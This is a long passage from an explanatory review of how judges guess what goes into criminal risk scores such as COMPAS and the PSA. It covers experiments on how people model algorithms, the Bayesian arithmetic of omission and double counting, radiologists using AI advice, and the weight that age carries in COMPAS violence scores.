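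The judges who used the PSA were more divided. One said they never looked at the recommendations when making decisions in court, and another had "pretty much disregarded" the scores. A third accepted the recommendation when the score was at either end of the scale, but went back to the individual risk factors when it was in the middle. A fourth tended to follow the recommendation, for consistency, when it was close to the judge's own view. Virginia's sentencing records show a similar spread. In a longer article, also called *Judging Risk* (2020), Garrett and Monahan found that judges there varied greatly in how they used the state's instrument and were quite divided in their attitudes to it. Pruss cites another Virginia study in which people just either side of the cutoff for "low risk" received sharply different sentences, which suggests that at least some judges take notice of the category.

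What judges say about a score's effect on them may also be unreliable. At Loomis's sentencing, Horne gave the COMPAS scores among his reasons. After Loomis challenged the sentence because of them, Horne told the court that they had made no difference to it. Yacoby and colleagues point to experiments in which people underestimated how much an algorithm's advice had influenced them. Judges may also have a motive for playing down that influence, they add, because their professional standing depends on their own judgment. They worry that a judge who wrongly believes that a score has no effect on her will be less likely to scrutinise it. She would then also have little reason to find out what went into it.

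## How do people form beliefs about a score that nobody has explained?

A judge who receives a score without a list of its inputs has to guess what went into it. Nobody seems to have asked judges for those guesses and traced where they came from. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied how other people, mostly volunteers recruited online, make such guesses about risk scores, chatbots, medical software and social media feeds. Their experiments suggest several ways a judge could come to believe that a score includes the seriousness of the crime.

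### Projection

People often work out what someone else thinks by asking what they would think in the same position. Psychologists call this *projection*. A judge who projects onto a risk score assumes that it is based on the facts she would use. The judges in the study by Yacoby and colleagues said that whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour helped them decide whether a defendant was a risk to society. If they project onto the score, they will expect it to take the charge into account too.

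Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, tested projection using predictions of reoffending. They asked 400 people online to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood how they would estimate the risk that a prisoner would reoffend if released. The participants then read that either a judge or an algorithm makes this estimate, and rated how well they understood how the judge or algorithm does this. The two ratings were more closely correlated for the judge (0.76, where 1 is a perfect match) than for the algorithm (0.48).

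A correlation could also arise because some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers tried to change how well people thought they understood their own judgment. They told some participants that estimating risk is easy and others that it is very difficult. Those told it was easy rated their understanding of the judge at 4.64 on average, against 3.76 for those told it was difficult. The ratings for the algorithm were almost the same in both groups, 3.96 and 3.99.

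The stronger test found projection onto the judge but not onto the algorithm. It could have missed a weak effect, though, because it moved people's ratings of their own understanding by only about half a point. The study measured how well people felt they understood the algorithm, but not which facts they thought it used.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) reports clearer signs of projection onto a machine. The two economists took 414 maths problems from an international school test and measured how difficult each was for people. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and its mistakes were unrelated to how difficult people found the problems. The economists then asked 911 participants to predict how ChatGPT would do, and another 222 to predict how a randomly chosen person would do. Participants wrongly expected ChatGPT to do worse on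 problems that are hard for people, though the effect was about half as strong as in the predictions about a person.

That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but the finding is about the people making the predictions. A bigger problem in applying the finding to courts is that these people predicted where a program would succeed, not what information it used. ChatGPT also converses like a person, while a risk score is only a number on a form. A judge might instead project their own reasoning onto the people who designed the score, and assume that no sensible criminologist would ignore an armed robbery, but none of these experiments tested that.

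If judges do project, they will assume that a score includes whatever they consider a sign of danger, and overlook inputs that they would not use themselves. Their assumptions may differ from one judge to another. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, a 2018 paper based on surveys of 576 people, found considerable disagreement about which facts a risk algorithm can fairly use. People's answers depended partly on whether they thought a fact was relevant, reliable and a matter of the defendant's own choice. If judges disagree as much about what matters, projection would give them a variety of false beliefs, not only the belief that the score includes the present crime.

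### Names and labels

The name of a risk score usually refers to what the score predicts, but a reader can think it describes the inputs. The judge who was puzzled by a score for "new criminal activity" may have made this mistake. The word "violence" is just as ambiguous. The PSA's violence flag takes into account whether the crime before the judge is violent, but the COMPAS violent recidivism scale does not, so a judge who assumes that any score with "violence" in its name must include that crime will be wrong about the COMPAS scale.

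Designers turn probabilities into a few categories, such as "high risk". *Forks Over Knives* (2020) points out that this throws away information and that the instruments generally don't show how uncertain the category is. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) works out what a "High Violence Risk" flag can mean when violence is rare. Suppose that 3% of defendants would commit a violent offence, and that the instrument flags those defendants four times as often as the others. The flag raises the odds of violence from 3:97 to 12:97, so about 11% of flagged defendants, or one in nine, would commit a violent offence.

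A judge who reads the flag as "will probably be violent" therefore greatly overestimates the danger. She may also assume that only something serious, such as the present charge, could have produced such an alarming label. It is a guess that judges reason this way, and the calculation doesn't show what any reader believes.

The closest experiment on presentation is by Dreyfuss and Raux. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a maths problem to a person or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people, who got 78% of them right compared with the AI's 66%, and the hard ones to the AI, which got 66% right compared with people's 23%.

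For 59 participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. For the other 58, the researchers called it a "black box" and removed all humanlike features. At the end, 34% of the first group chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the second. In the first group, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% in the second.

The way the researchers presented the program affected what people concluded about it, even after 60 rounds of results. But the groups were small, and the name was only one of several things that differed between them. Dreyfuss and Raux also didn't study beliefs about inputs. To find out whether a title such as "violent recidivism" misleads judges about the inputs, someone would have to show them the same score under different titles, and apparently nobody has.

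### What the form shows

People may also assume that a score uses whatever appears next to it. That assumption is fairly accurate for a PSA report, but not for the "Current Violence" bar on a COMPAS chart or for most of the COMPAS questionnaire.

The best evidence on this kind of guess comes from social media. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) asked 1,250 people in the United States to work out a hidden rule for ranking political posts. They had considered using predictions of reoffending, but wanted something closer to their participants' everyday lives. Each participant saw posts ordered by one of 25 rules. One rule put the posts with the most likes first, and another counted words such as "I" and "my". Under every rule, the posts showed their date and their numbers of likes, views, replies and retweets. Participants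 then practised predicting which of two new posts would rank higher, with feedback, before a test without feedback.

Among participants whose rule did not use likes, views or similar counts, 44% thought it did. Smaller shares wrongly thought their rule used the time of posting (19%) or the political leaning of the post (17%). This experiment is closer to the mistake about COMPAS than the others are, because participants said which facts they thought the algorithm used, the researchers knew which ones it did use, and a large minority of participants wrongly included facts that were in plain view.

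It isn't clear, though, that participants included the likes because the counts were visible, since they would also have known that real platforms promote popular posts. Popowski and colleagues think displaying the counts makes a difference, but all their participants saw them, so there is no comparison group. The same problem would arise with a judge, who sees the charge on the report but has also spent a career treating charges as important.

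Some participants considered the likes and correctly ruled them out. Participants predicted 85% of the rankings correctly when the rule was a single familiar idea that the program applied much as a person would. For the other rules they predicted 54%, barely better than chance. Risk scores probably belong with the harder rules, since they add up several facts with different weights. If so, a judge would have trouble working out the inputs from the scores alone, but this too is an inference from social media to courts.

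### Surprising cases

Even a judge who sees hundreds of scores may not learn much from the ones that surprise her. In the social media experiment, more than 50 participants said they reacted to a wrong prediction by adding another fact to their theory. One started with the time of posting, added replies, retweets and likes after a few mistakes, and thought that political text might matter too. Participants with such theories usually didn't say how the facts combined, which made the theories hard to disprove.

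A judge could keep a false belief about a risk score in the same way. Suppose she thinks the score includes the present charge, and then sees a low score for a man accused of armed robbery. She could conclude that the charge isn't an input, or she could keep her belief by concluding that the man's clean record outweighed the charge.

False beliefs can also survive because they often lead to correct predictions. Popowski and colleagues found that 8% of participants got at least 80% of their predictions right with little or no idea of the real rule. One participant put shorter posts first and was right 87% of the time, although the real rule was a ratio of likes, retweets and views. If defendants with serious charges also tend to have long records, a judge who thinks the score measures how serious the charge is will usually see the scores she expects. She will be wrong about someone with no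 record who is accused of a terrible crime, but she may see few such cases.

Experiments with language models suggest that people are selective about what they learn from a single case. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed people a model's answer to one question and asked whether it changed their expectations of how the model would answer another. They collected 18,972 responses, and for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's expectations did not change.

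*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's abilities to go together, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence that they didn't. That seems to be the opposite of the selective learning that Vafa and colleagues found. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest a way to explain the selective learning. People may carry a lesson from maths to physics because they think the two need similar abilities, but not from maths to literature. By analogy, a judge who sees an implausible score in one domestic violence case might distrust the scores in other violent cases without changing her view of the scores in theft cases.

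Surprising mistakes can greatly reduce people's belief in a system's performance. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some answers were close to the question and others were bizarre. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for instance, advice on where to install it is close, while a recommendation of baby food is bizarre. Both are equally useless, but the bizarre answers reduced people's belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen bizarre answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others.

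A judge may find it just as bizarre when a murder suspect gets the lowest PSA score for new arrest, and she could take it as a sign that the instrument doesn't work. No one has tested whether judges react this way, and the experiments with chatbots and language models measured beliefs about performance, not about inputs. Judges also get much slower feedback than the participants did. A new arrest may come months after the decision, and if the defendant stays in jail, the judge never finds out whether he would have been arrested again.

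### Why people may not ask

A judge could ask what the score includes instead of guessing, but she may not if she thinks she already knows. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Their participants rated their own understanding lower after writing a detailed explanation. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining something unrelated also exposes the illusion. In a 2010 review, *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil called ordinary people's explanations "remarkably coarse" and full of gaps.

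Researchers have demonstrated this illusion for COMPAS itself, although not with judges. In another experiment by Bonezzi and colleagues, 400 people read that either a judge on a parole board or the COMPAS software estimates a prisoner's risk. Some rated their understanding straight away. Others first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they didn't know something. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7:

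| Who estimates the risk | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| COMPAS | 3.96 | 3.03 |

People rated their understanding of the decisions lower after having to explain them, by about 0.9 points for COMPAS and more than 2 for the judge. The researchers found the same pattern for recruiters and radiologists. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, also found that people overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions and believe they understand these better than algorithms' decisions.

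Bonezzi and colleagues found that people overestimate their understanding of a risk algorithm, but less than they overestimate their understanding of a person. They also found that people demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. Both findings are evidence against the idea that judges fail to ask about a score because they feel they understand it. But the participants were members of the public, and a judge who sees COMPAS reports every week may feel more confident.

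Publishing a formula could also make people more confident. According to *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak), people who believe they can look up an explanation of an algorithm feel they understand it better, even if they never read the explanation. They may then rely on the algorithm without good reason. The PSA's points are on a public website, so a judge who knows this could feel well informed without having looked at them. No one has tested this with judges either.

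The claim that people who feel informed don't ask for explanations has less support. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues on theoretical, not experimental, grounds that users who think they already understand a system dismiss explanations as redundant. Pruss reported that at least one Pennsylvania judge did want to see the maths.

The illusion would only help preserve a false belief a judge already had, and doesn't predict which inputs she will wrongly assume. It may also be weaker for inputs than for the way a formula combines them. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, note that adults judge their knowledge of facts much more accurately than their ability to explain things. Whether a score uses the present charge is a matter of fact, so a judge might say she understands the score but, if asked whether it uses the charge, admit that she doesn't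 know.

### Where the guesses would differ

Projection, labels and the form could each lead a judge to think that the COMPAS violence score includes a violent robbery, so the mistake alone doesn't reveal its cause. Her beliefs about other facts might. None of the facts in this table affects either COMPAS recidivism score, but each way of guessing would lead her to include different ones:

| Fact | If she projects | If she goes by the score's name | If she goes by the form |
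|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's injuries, which appear only in the police report | Included, if she sees them as a sign of danger | Included in the violence score only | Not included |
| The "Current Violence" bar on the chart | Included, if she sees it as a sign of danger | Included in the violence score only | Included in both scores |
| The answers about boredom | Not included, unless she thinks boredom matters | Not included | Included in both scores, if she has seen the questionnaire |

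How to correct the mistake depends on its cause. Moving the "Current Violence" bar to another page might help a judge who infers what the score includes from the form, and a clearer title might help one who infers it from the score's name. Neither change would do much for a judge who thinks any sensible estimate of risk must include the crime.

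## What does a wrong belief about the inputs do to a decision?

A judge who wrongly believes that a risk score includes the seriousness of the crime may or may not make a worse decision as a result. If seriousness adds nothing to the prediction, her estimate of the chance of re-arrest is still right. But she can still misjudge how bad a new offence would be, or how much punishment the defendant deserves.

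### Adding a fact to a score

The calculation is easier in odds than in percentages. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 30% chance of re-arrest means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. To add a further fact, the judge multiplies these odds by the fact's *likelihood ratio*. This is the share of people with the fact among those who go on to a new arrest, divided by the share among those who don't:

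*updated odds = odds from the score × likelihood ratio of the fact among people with that score*

In an invented example, a court has 1,000 defendants with a score of 30%, and the score is accurate, so 300 of them go on to a new arrest and 700 do not. The formula ignores the circumstances of the crime. Among the 300, 45% had threatened the victim with a gun, compared with 20% of the 700, so the likelihood ratio of the gun is 45 divided by 20, or 2.25. The score of 30% is equivalent to odds of 300 to 700, or 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 2.25 gives 0.96, which is a chance of about 49%. A head count gives the same answer. The gun users include 135 of the 300 and 140 of the 700, so 135 of the 275 gun users, or 49%, go on to a new arrest.

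If the formula had used the gun and given it the right weight, the score for those 275 people would have been 49%. That score would already reflect everything the gun adds, so the likelihood ratio of the gun given the score would be 1, and multiplying by it would change nothing. If the formula had used the gun but given it too little weight, the ratio would be above 1, and the judge would still have reason to raise the estimate.

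A judge who wrongly thinks the formula counted the gun will stay at 30%, an omission error. If the formula did count it and she adds it again, she multiplies odds of 0.96 by 2.25 and reaches 68%, which is double counting. Both mistakes also affect defendants who had no gun. Of the 725 people without one, 165 are arrested again, so the right estimate for them is 23%.

| Did the formula use the gun? | What the judge believes | Her estimate if there was a gun | Her estimate if there was no gun |
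|---|---|---|---|
| No | It did not (correct) | 49% | 23% |
| No | It did (omission error) | 30% | 30% |
| Yes | It did (correct) | 49% | 23% |
| Yes | It did not (double counting) | 68% | 17% |

The omission error makes the two groups look the same, and double counting exaggerates the difference between them. The table assumes that the judge adjusts in both directions. In practice she may raise her estimate when there was a gun and forget to lower it when there wasn't, and then her estimates will be too high on average.

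Doctors can make the same two mistakes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a physician who doesn't realise that an AI recommendation already incorporates key test results and counts them again, and another who trusts a recommendation that leaves out important facts about the patient and discounts her own assessment.

Judges are unlikely to do this arithmetic in court. It would also be difficult, because the usual reports give a COMPAS decile or a PSA score, neither of which is a probability, so a judge would first have to find out how often people with that score are arrested again. But any judge who adjusts a score by intuition is implicitly choosing a likelihood ratio, and the calculation shows what the right adjustment would have been.

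### Why a judge's experience can suggest the wrong ratio

Even a judge who knows that the formula ignores a fact can adjust the score too much for it. Facts about defendants are often correlated, so the score may already partly reflect the missing fact through a closely related one that the formula uses.

In another invented example, a formula uses only a person's record. It gives a score of 60% to everyone with a long record and 20% to everyone with a clean one. There are 1,000 defendants of each kind, and people with long records are much more likely to face a felony charge.

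| | Felony charge | New arrests among them | Misdemeanour charge | New arrests among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long record | 750 | 450 (60%) | 250 | 150 (60%) |
| Clean record | 150 | 30 (20%) | 850 | 170 (20%) |
| Everyone | 900 | 480 (53%) | 1,100 | 320 (29%) |

A judge who has seen all these people will correctly notice that those charged with felonies return more often (53% against 29%). Felony charges are more common among all the people who return (60%) than among those who don't (35%), a likelihood ratio of 1.71. If she applies that ratio to a man with a clean record and a felony charge, she raises his risk from 20% to 30%. But his risk is still 20%, because the charge makes no difference among people with the same record. She has counted part of his risk twice, even though the charge was never an input to the score.

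The opposite can happen too. If most people facing serious charges had clean records, a judge relying on experience would underestimate how strongly those charges predict re-arrest among people with the same score.

A list of inputs can show a judge what a risk score leaves out, but not how much to adjust for it. Rudin argued that if the COMPAS model were transparent, a judge could see directly that it does not consider the seriousness of the crime. The judge would then know not to assume the score already covers it. But the formula doesn't contain the amount to add, so someone would have to work that out from the records of people with similar scores.

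### Chance, harm and blame

The seriousness of a crime seems to help predict some outcomes more than others, judging by the PSA's violence flag and Northpointe's exceptions for domestic and sexual assault. But both concern the type of offence more than how serious a particular crime was, and neither provides a likelihood ratio that a judge could apply.

If Northpointe is right that the current offence doesn't help to predict violence in general, the likelihood ratio of a violent charge, given the COMPAS violence score, is close to 1. In that case, a judge who wrongly thinks the score includes the charge won't adjust for it and will estimate the chance of violence correctly, while a judge who knows the charge is missing and raises her estimate to make up for it will overestimate that chance.

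The mistake can still matter, because a risk score gives only the chance of an event and not how bad the event would be. The relation between chance and harm can be written as a rule. It comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, who use it to describe doctors deciding whether a patient needs treatment. Applied to bail, with detention and release as the only choices, the rule is to detain someone if

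*odds of a new offence > cost of detaining someone needlessly ÷ cost of releasing someone who then offends*

A judge may decide differently about two defendants with the same score because their likely offences differ in harm. Suppose each has a 30% chance of a new offence. The first is likely to shoplift, and the judge considers a needless detention twice as bad as another theft. She would detain him only if the chance were above 67% (odds of 2 to 1), so she releases him. The second is likely to commit a shooting, which she considers four times as bad as a needless detention. She would detain him if the chance were above 20% (odds of 1 to 4), so she does.

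A judge who believes the score already accounts for how serious the harm would be has no reason to set two thresholds. She will treat both men as 30% cases and release both or detain both. Even if she estimates the chance perfectly, she makes an omission error because she leaves out the harm.

The present crime is only a rough guide to future harm, though. Someone who committed one terrible crime won't necessarily commit another, and whether serious crimes tend to be followed by other serious ones is an empirical question. A score that predicts something narrower, such as a new violent arrest, solves part of the problem, but "violent" still covers both a fist fight and a killing.

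A likelihood ratio cannot measure blame. At sentencing, a judge who thinks a low score already accounts for the seriousness of the crime could pass too light a sentence, even though she has not misjudged what the defendant is likely to do. Before trial, the court has not found the defendant guilty, so what he would deserve if convicted is not a reason to detain him.

It follows that using the same fact twice is not always double counting. If a judge considers a gun once as a sign of danger and once as a reason for more punishment, she is answering two different questions. It becomes double counting when she uses it twice to answer the same one. (Youth is an awkward case, since it raises the chance of re-arrest and may reduce blame.)

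### Radiologists who knew what the AI had seen

So far the judge has combined the facts correctly, apart from her belief about the inputs, but real professionals may not. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, but the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's estimates of the chance of each disease, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, including the doctor's notes and laboratory results.

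The AI, CheXpert, had learned from 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image. It therefore didn't use the clinical history, much as the COMPAS score a judge sees doesn't use the circumstances of the crime. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by comparing each answer with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%. Seeing the AI's estimates did not significantly improve their accuracy, even though it moved their answers 18.3% closer to the AI's. The estimates made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, but less accurate when it was uncertain.

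Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a version of the odds calculation that allows for two mistakes. They write the radiologist's final odds as

*log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate) + d × log(her own odds)*

A radiologist who correctly combines the AI's estimate with her own opinion gives each a weight of 1. The researchers estimated the weight on the AI's estimate (*b*) at 0.26 and the weight on the radiologist's own opinion (*d*) at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's estimate far too little weight compared with their own opinion. A radiologist who starts at 30% and receives an AI estimate with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 should reach 49%, but with these weights she reaches only about 37%.

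The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This mistake can lead a radiologist to change her estimate in the wrong direction. For example, she might see a shadow on the image and put the chance of disease at 60%, while the AI puts it at 40%. If only 20% of all patients have the disease, 40% looks like evidence for it, so she raises her estimate. But if the AI usually gives a higher figure for patients with such a shadow, 40% is evidence against the disease, and she should lower her estimate.

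In 22.5% of the readings, ignoring the overlap pointed a radiologist in the wrong direction in this way, and the AI's advice increased her average error in those readings. The harm comes from ignoring the overlap, since the researchers show mathematically that giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make her decisions worse than they would have been without it.

False beliefs about the inputs don't easily explain these results. The researchers told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, showed them 50 examples, and made them answer comprehension questions correctly before they began. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong mental model of the AI. A radiologist can know that the AI used the image without knowing which features mattered or how often the AI's reading would match her own.

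A judge can count the same information twice when, as in the Loomis case, a score computed largely from the defendant's file seems to confirm her own reading of it. She can make this mistake even if she knows every input. Amin and colleagues work out in theory when the harm from this kind of mistake outweighs the benefit of the advice. If a person ignores the overlap between her information and the AI's, the advice still helps her when the overlap is small. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, and only a much better one improves them. When she and the AI share most of their information, the decision is always best left to her alone or to the AI alone.

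Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that, in the best division of labour they could identify, either the radiologist or the AI handled most cases alone. This doesn't settle who should decide in court, because a judge has to weigh harm and blame as well as a probability. The experiment also used images and an algorithm from 2019, and nobody has run the same test with judges. But the experiment suggests that people can have correct beliefs about the inputs and still combine a score and a fact incorrectly.

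### Leaving out a fact that the judge can still see

Designers sometimes leave a fact out of a formula on purpose, for instance because they don't want race or gender to affect decisions. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that this can backfire when the person making the final decision can still see the fact. The paper is about legally protected groups, but the same mathematics applies when the groups are people charged with violent crimes and people charged with non-violent ones.

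A judge might expect people with violent charges to have a re-arrest rate 20 percentage points higher than otherwise similar people with non-violent charges, when the real gap is 5 points. If the formula leaves out the charge, its predictions are averages over both groups. They can correct her estimate of the overall rate but not of the gap, so she still assumes a 20-point difference. If the formula uses the charge, she sees separate predictions for the two groups and learns that the gap is smaller than she thought.

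In the simplest version of their model, with two groups of equal size, the gap in the judge's decisions after seeing separate predictions is on average

*(1 − w) × the gap she believed in + w × the real gap*

Here *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much she trusts the predictions over her own earlier beliefs. It grows with the number of past cases behind the predictions. If *w* is one half, her gap falls from 20 points to 12.5. With a very large number of cases, the gap falls to nearly 5.

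Leaving out the charge would remove the gap if courts applied the predictions automatically, but when this judge decides, it preserves her entire exaggerated gap. The researchers prove that the reversal holds more generally when there are enough past cases, as long as the judge overestimates the difference and is at least somewhat open to changing her mind. With enough cases, her decisions are also more accurate when the formula uses the fact.

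The model assumes that the judge knows whether the formula used the charge. The same equations can be used to work out what happens when she is wrong. If the formula leaves out the charge but she believes it is included, she reads the average for both groups as a prediction about people with this man's charge. She then moves both groups towards the same number:

| Does the formula use the charge? | What the judge believes | Gap in her decisions if *w* is one half | Gap with a very large number of past cases |
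|---|---|---|---|
| No | It does not (correct) | 20 points | 20 points |
| Yes | It does (correct) | 12.5 points | 5 points |
| No | It does (omission error) | 10 points | 0 points |

In this example, the omission error brings the judge closer to the real gap of 5 points than a correct belief about the formula would. Her false belief about the inputs partly cancels her false belief about violent charges. If she learned that COMPAS ignores the crime, she might start adding 20 points that the evidence doesn't justify.

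Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment, with results they describe as preliminary. They asked 1,241 people online to predict how others had done on a maths test, given each test-taker's age, gender and education. Participants also saw an average score for similar test-takers. Some saw averages for men and women together, while others saw averages for the test-taker's own gender only.

Women had done better than men overall, but participants who saw the combined averages predicted better results for men. Among those who saw separate averages, the predicted gap was indistinguishable from zero. This fits the model, but the cause was more complicated than a belief that women are worse at maths. When men and women had the same mix of ages and education, participants who saw the combined averages rated them about equally. They seem to have misjudged how education and age relate to maths scores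 for each gender. Women in the sample were less likely to have a four-year degree, so a mistake about education also affected the comparison between men and women.

### Paying more attention to risk

A score could also change decisions when judges have no false beliefs about its inputs. Judges deciding bail or a sentence consider several things, including the defendant's liberty, and a number labelled "risk" may make them think harder about risk. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this idea with 2,140 people recruited online.

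About half of the participants considered defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered people applying for a government loan to improve their home. Within each half, some saw a risk score and some did not. The researchers asked some participants to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, or that an applicant would fail to repay. They asked others to decide whether to release the defendant or approve the loan.

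The study needed two tasks because a score can lead to more detentions either by making people think a defendant is more dangerous or by making them less willing to accept the same danger. Green and Chen used the first group's estimates to work out how risky each case would have seemed to the people making decisions. They used separate groups because asking the decision-makers about risk would itself have drawn their attention to it.

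The score improved people's estimates of risk, but it also changed what they did at a given level of perceived risk. In the bail cases, the chance of detention rose more steeply as a defendant seemed more dangerous. In simulations based on these results, this change alone increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, people became more cautious at every level of risk, which reduced aid by 8.3%.

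This suggests that false beliefs about a score's inputs don't explain all of its effects. But Green and Chen don't report asking participants what they thought the score included, so false beliefs may have contributed. For instance, someone who thinks a risk score already accounts for how bad a new crime would be has less reason to consider that harm separately. Her decisions would then follow the risk more closely, as happened in the bail cases. The loan results are harder to explain this way, because believing the score covered everything wouldn't obviously make people more cautious about applicants at every level of risk.

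The bail score did use the type of offence, along with age, earlier arrests, earlier convictions and missed court dates. A participant who thought it took account of the charge was therefore partly right as far as the chance of re-arrest goes, but wrong if they thought it also reflected harm or blame. Telling some participants exactly what the score leaves out could help separate the two explanations. If their decisions still became more sensitive to risk, a false belief about the inputs could not be the whole reason.

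The participants were members of the public, and judges who make bail decisions every day may have firmer habits. Green and Chen point to research in which judges showed many of the same biases as other people. They also cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made those judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. The experiment recorded only their decisions, so it can't show whether the assessment changed their estimates of risk, the importance they gave to risk, or their view of what they still had to consider.

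## What happens when judges do not know how much youth counts?

Law professors Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* that a judge who doesn't know how much a risk score depends on age can unintentionally punish young people for being young. They estimated how much weight a secret formula gives to age. A later study examined how Virginia courts sentenced young people who had risk scores.

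### How youth could come to look like bad character

Young people tend to be more impulsive than older people, more easily influenced by friends, and less held back by what they could lose, so they are more likely to commit crimes. The same immaturity also makes them less to blame. The US Supreme Court relied on this reasoning when it barred the death penalty for juvenile offenders in 2005 and mandatory life sentences without parole for them in 2012. Some states also have more lenient rules for adults under 21 or 25.

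Stevenson and Slobogin allow that a judge could legitimately count youth both as a sign of danger and as a reason for less blame. They object to counting it as a reason for more blame, which they think a risk score can make a judge do unknowingly. A label such as "high risk of violence" suggests bad character as well as a high probability of violence, and judges often treat bad character as a reason for more punishment. If a defendant got the label mainly because he is 18, and the judge doesn't know that, she blames him for his age. She could do this even while treating his youth as a reason for less blame, because she knows his age but not how much it affected the score.

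Stevenson and Slobogin imagine two defendants. James is 18 and charged with possessing marijuana. He has another marijuana charge pending and has missed one court date. Carl is 40 and charged with aggravated assault. He has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine, and has spent two years in prison. Stevenson and Slobogin think the two could well get the same COMPAS violence score. That score may fairly reflect Carl's past choices, but James's would mostly reflect his age.

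Stevenson and Slobogin compare this with *Huckaby v. State*, a 1977 Florida Supreme Court case. A judge had followed a jury's recommendation and sentenced Benjamin Huckaby to death for raping a child under eleven. (Stevenson and Slobogin call the crime a murder, but their argument doesn't depend on that.) The judge accepted that Huckaby was seriously mentally ill, which counted in his favour, but also found that he had committed the crime in an especially heinous way, which counted against him. The court reversed the death sentence because, as far as the record showed, the illness had directly caused the heinous manner of the crime, so it couldn't both reduce Huckaby's blame and increase it.

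In the same way, James's youth can't reduce his blame and also increase it by producing a high risk score. But the Florida judge knew about the illness and the manner of the crime, so a higher court could see the conflict in the reasons he gave. When a judge gives weight to a "high risk" label, the judge's reasons may not show that the label resulted from age.

The least certain step in the argument is that judges read a risk label as a comment on character. Stevenson and Slobogin cite court opinions that mention character and dangerousness together, and the Supreme Court's statement that signs of danger "almost inevitably" harm a jury's view of a defendant's character. But that case concerned jurors who see a defendant in shackles, and a judge reading a number on a form may react differently. The PSA judge who was puzzled by a young man's score, for instance, blamed the instrument rather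 than the defendant.

### The weight of age in the COMPAS violence score

Northpointe acknowledges that age "carries a lot of weight" in the violence score. Stevenson and Slobogin estimated how much weight, using 4,020 cases from Broward County, Florida, where officials had scored defendants before trial in 2013 and 2014. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them to court and jail records. Stevenson and Slobogin added records of earlier imprisonment, then tested how well seven factors predicted the *score*, rather than whether the person reoffended: age, current charge, juvenile record, number of prior arrests, prior imprisonment, gender and race.

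Their measure is the share of the variation in scores that a factor explains. Suppose someone guesses every defendant's score by giving the average each time, and adds up the squares of the errors. If knowing each defendant's age reduces that total by 57%, age explains 57% of the variation. (The researchers used a version of this measure that also corrects for the number of variables.) A factor's *individual explanatory power* is what it explains when it is the only factor used. This includes anything it happens to share with related factors, as when older people have had more time to collect arrests. Its *marginal explanatory power* is what the full set of factors loses without it:

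*marginal power of age = share explained by all seven factors − share explained by the other six*

| Factors used | Share of the variation in violence scores explained |
|---|---|
| Age alone | 57% |
| Current charge, juvenile record, prior arrests and prior imprisonment | about 20% |
| Gender and race | 10% |
| Age and number of prior arrests | 68% |
| All seven | 72% |

The marginal power of age was 48%, so the other six factors together explained only about 24%. None of those six had a marginal power above 5%. Age mattered less for the COMPAS general recidivism score, where its individual power was 27% and its marginal power 23%. A judge who knew how much age counts for the violence score would therefore overestimate its role in the general score.

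In the reconstruction, the exact charge and its degree added 5% at most once the researchers had accounted for the other factors. This outside evidence fits Northpointe's statement that the violence score ignores the current offence, but doesn't prove it. The same result could occur if the charge were an input with a small weight, or if it weren't an input but was correlated with one the researchers didn't have.

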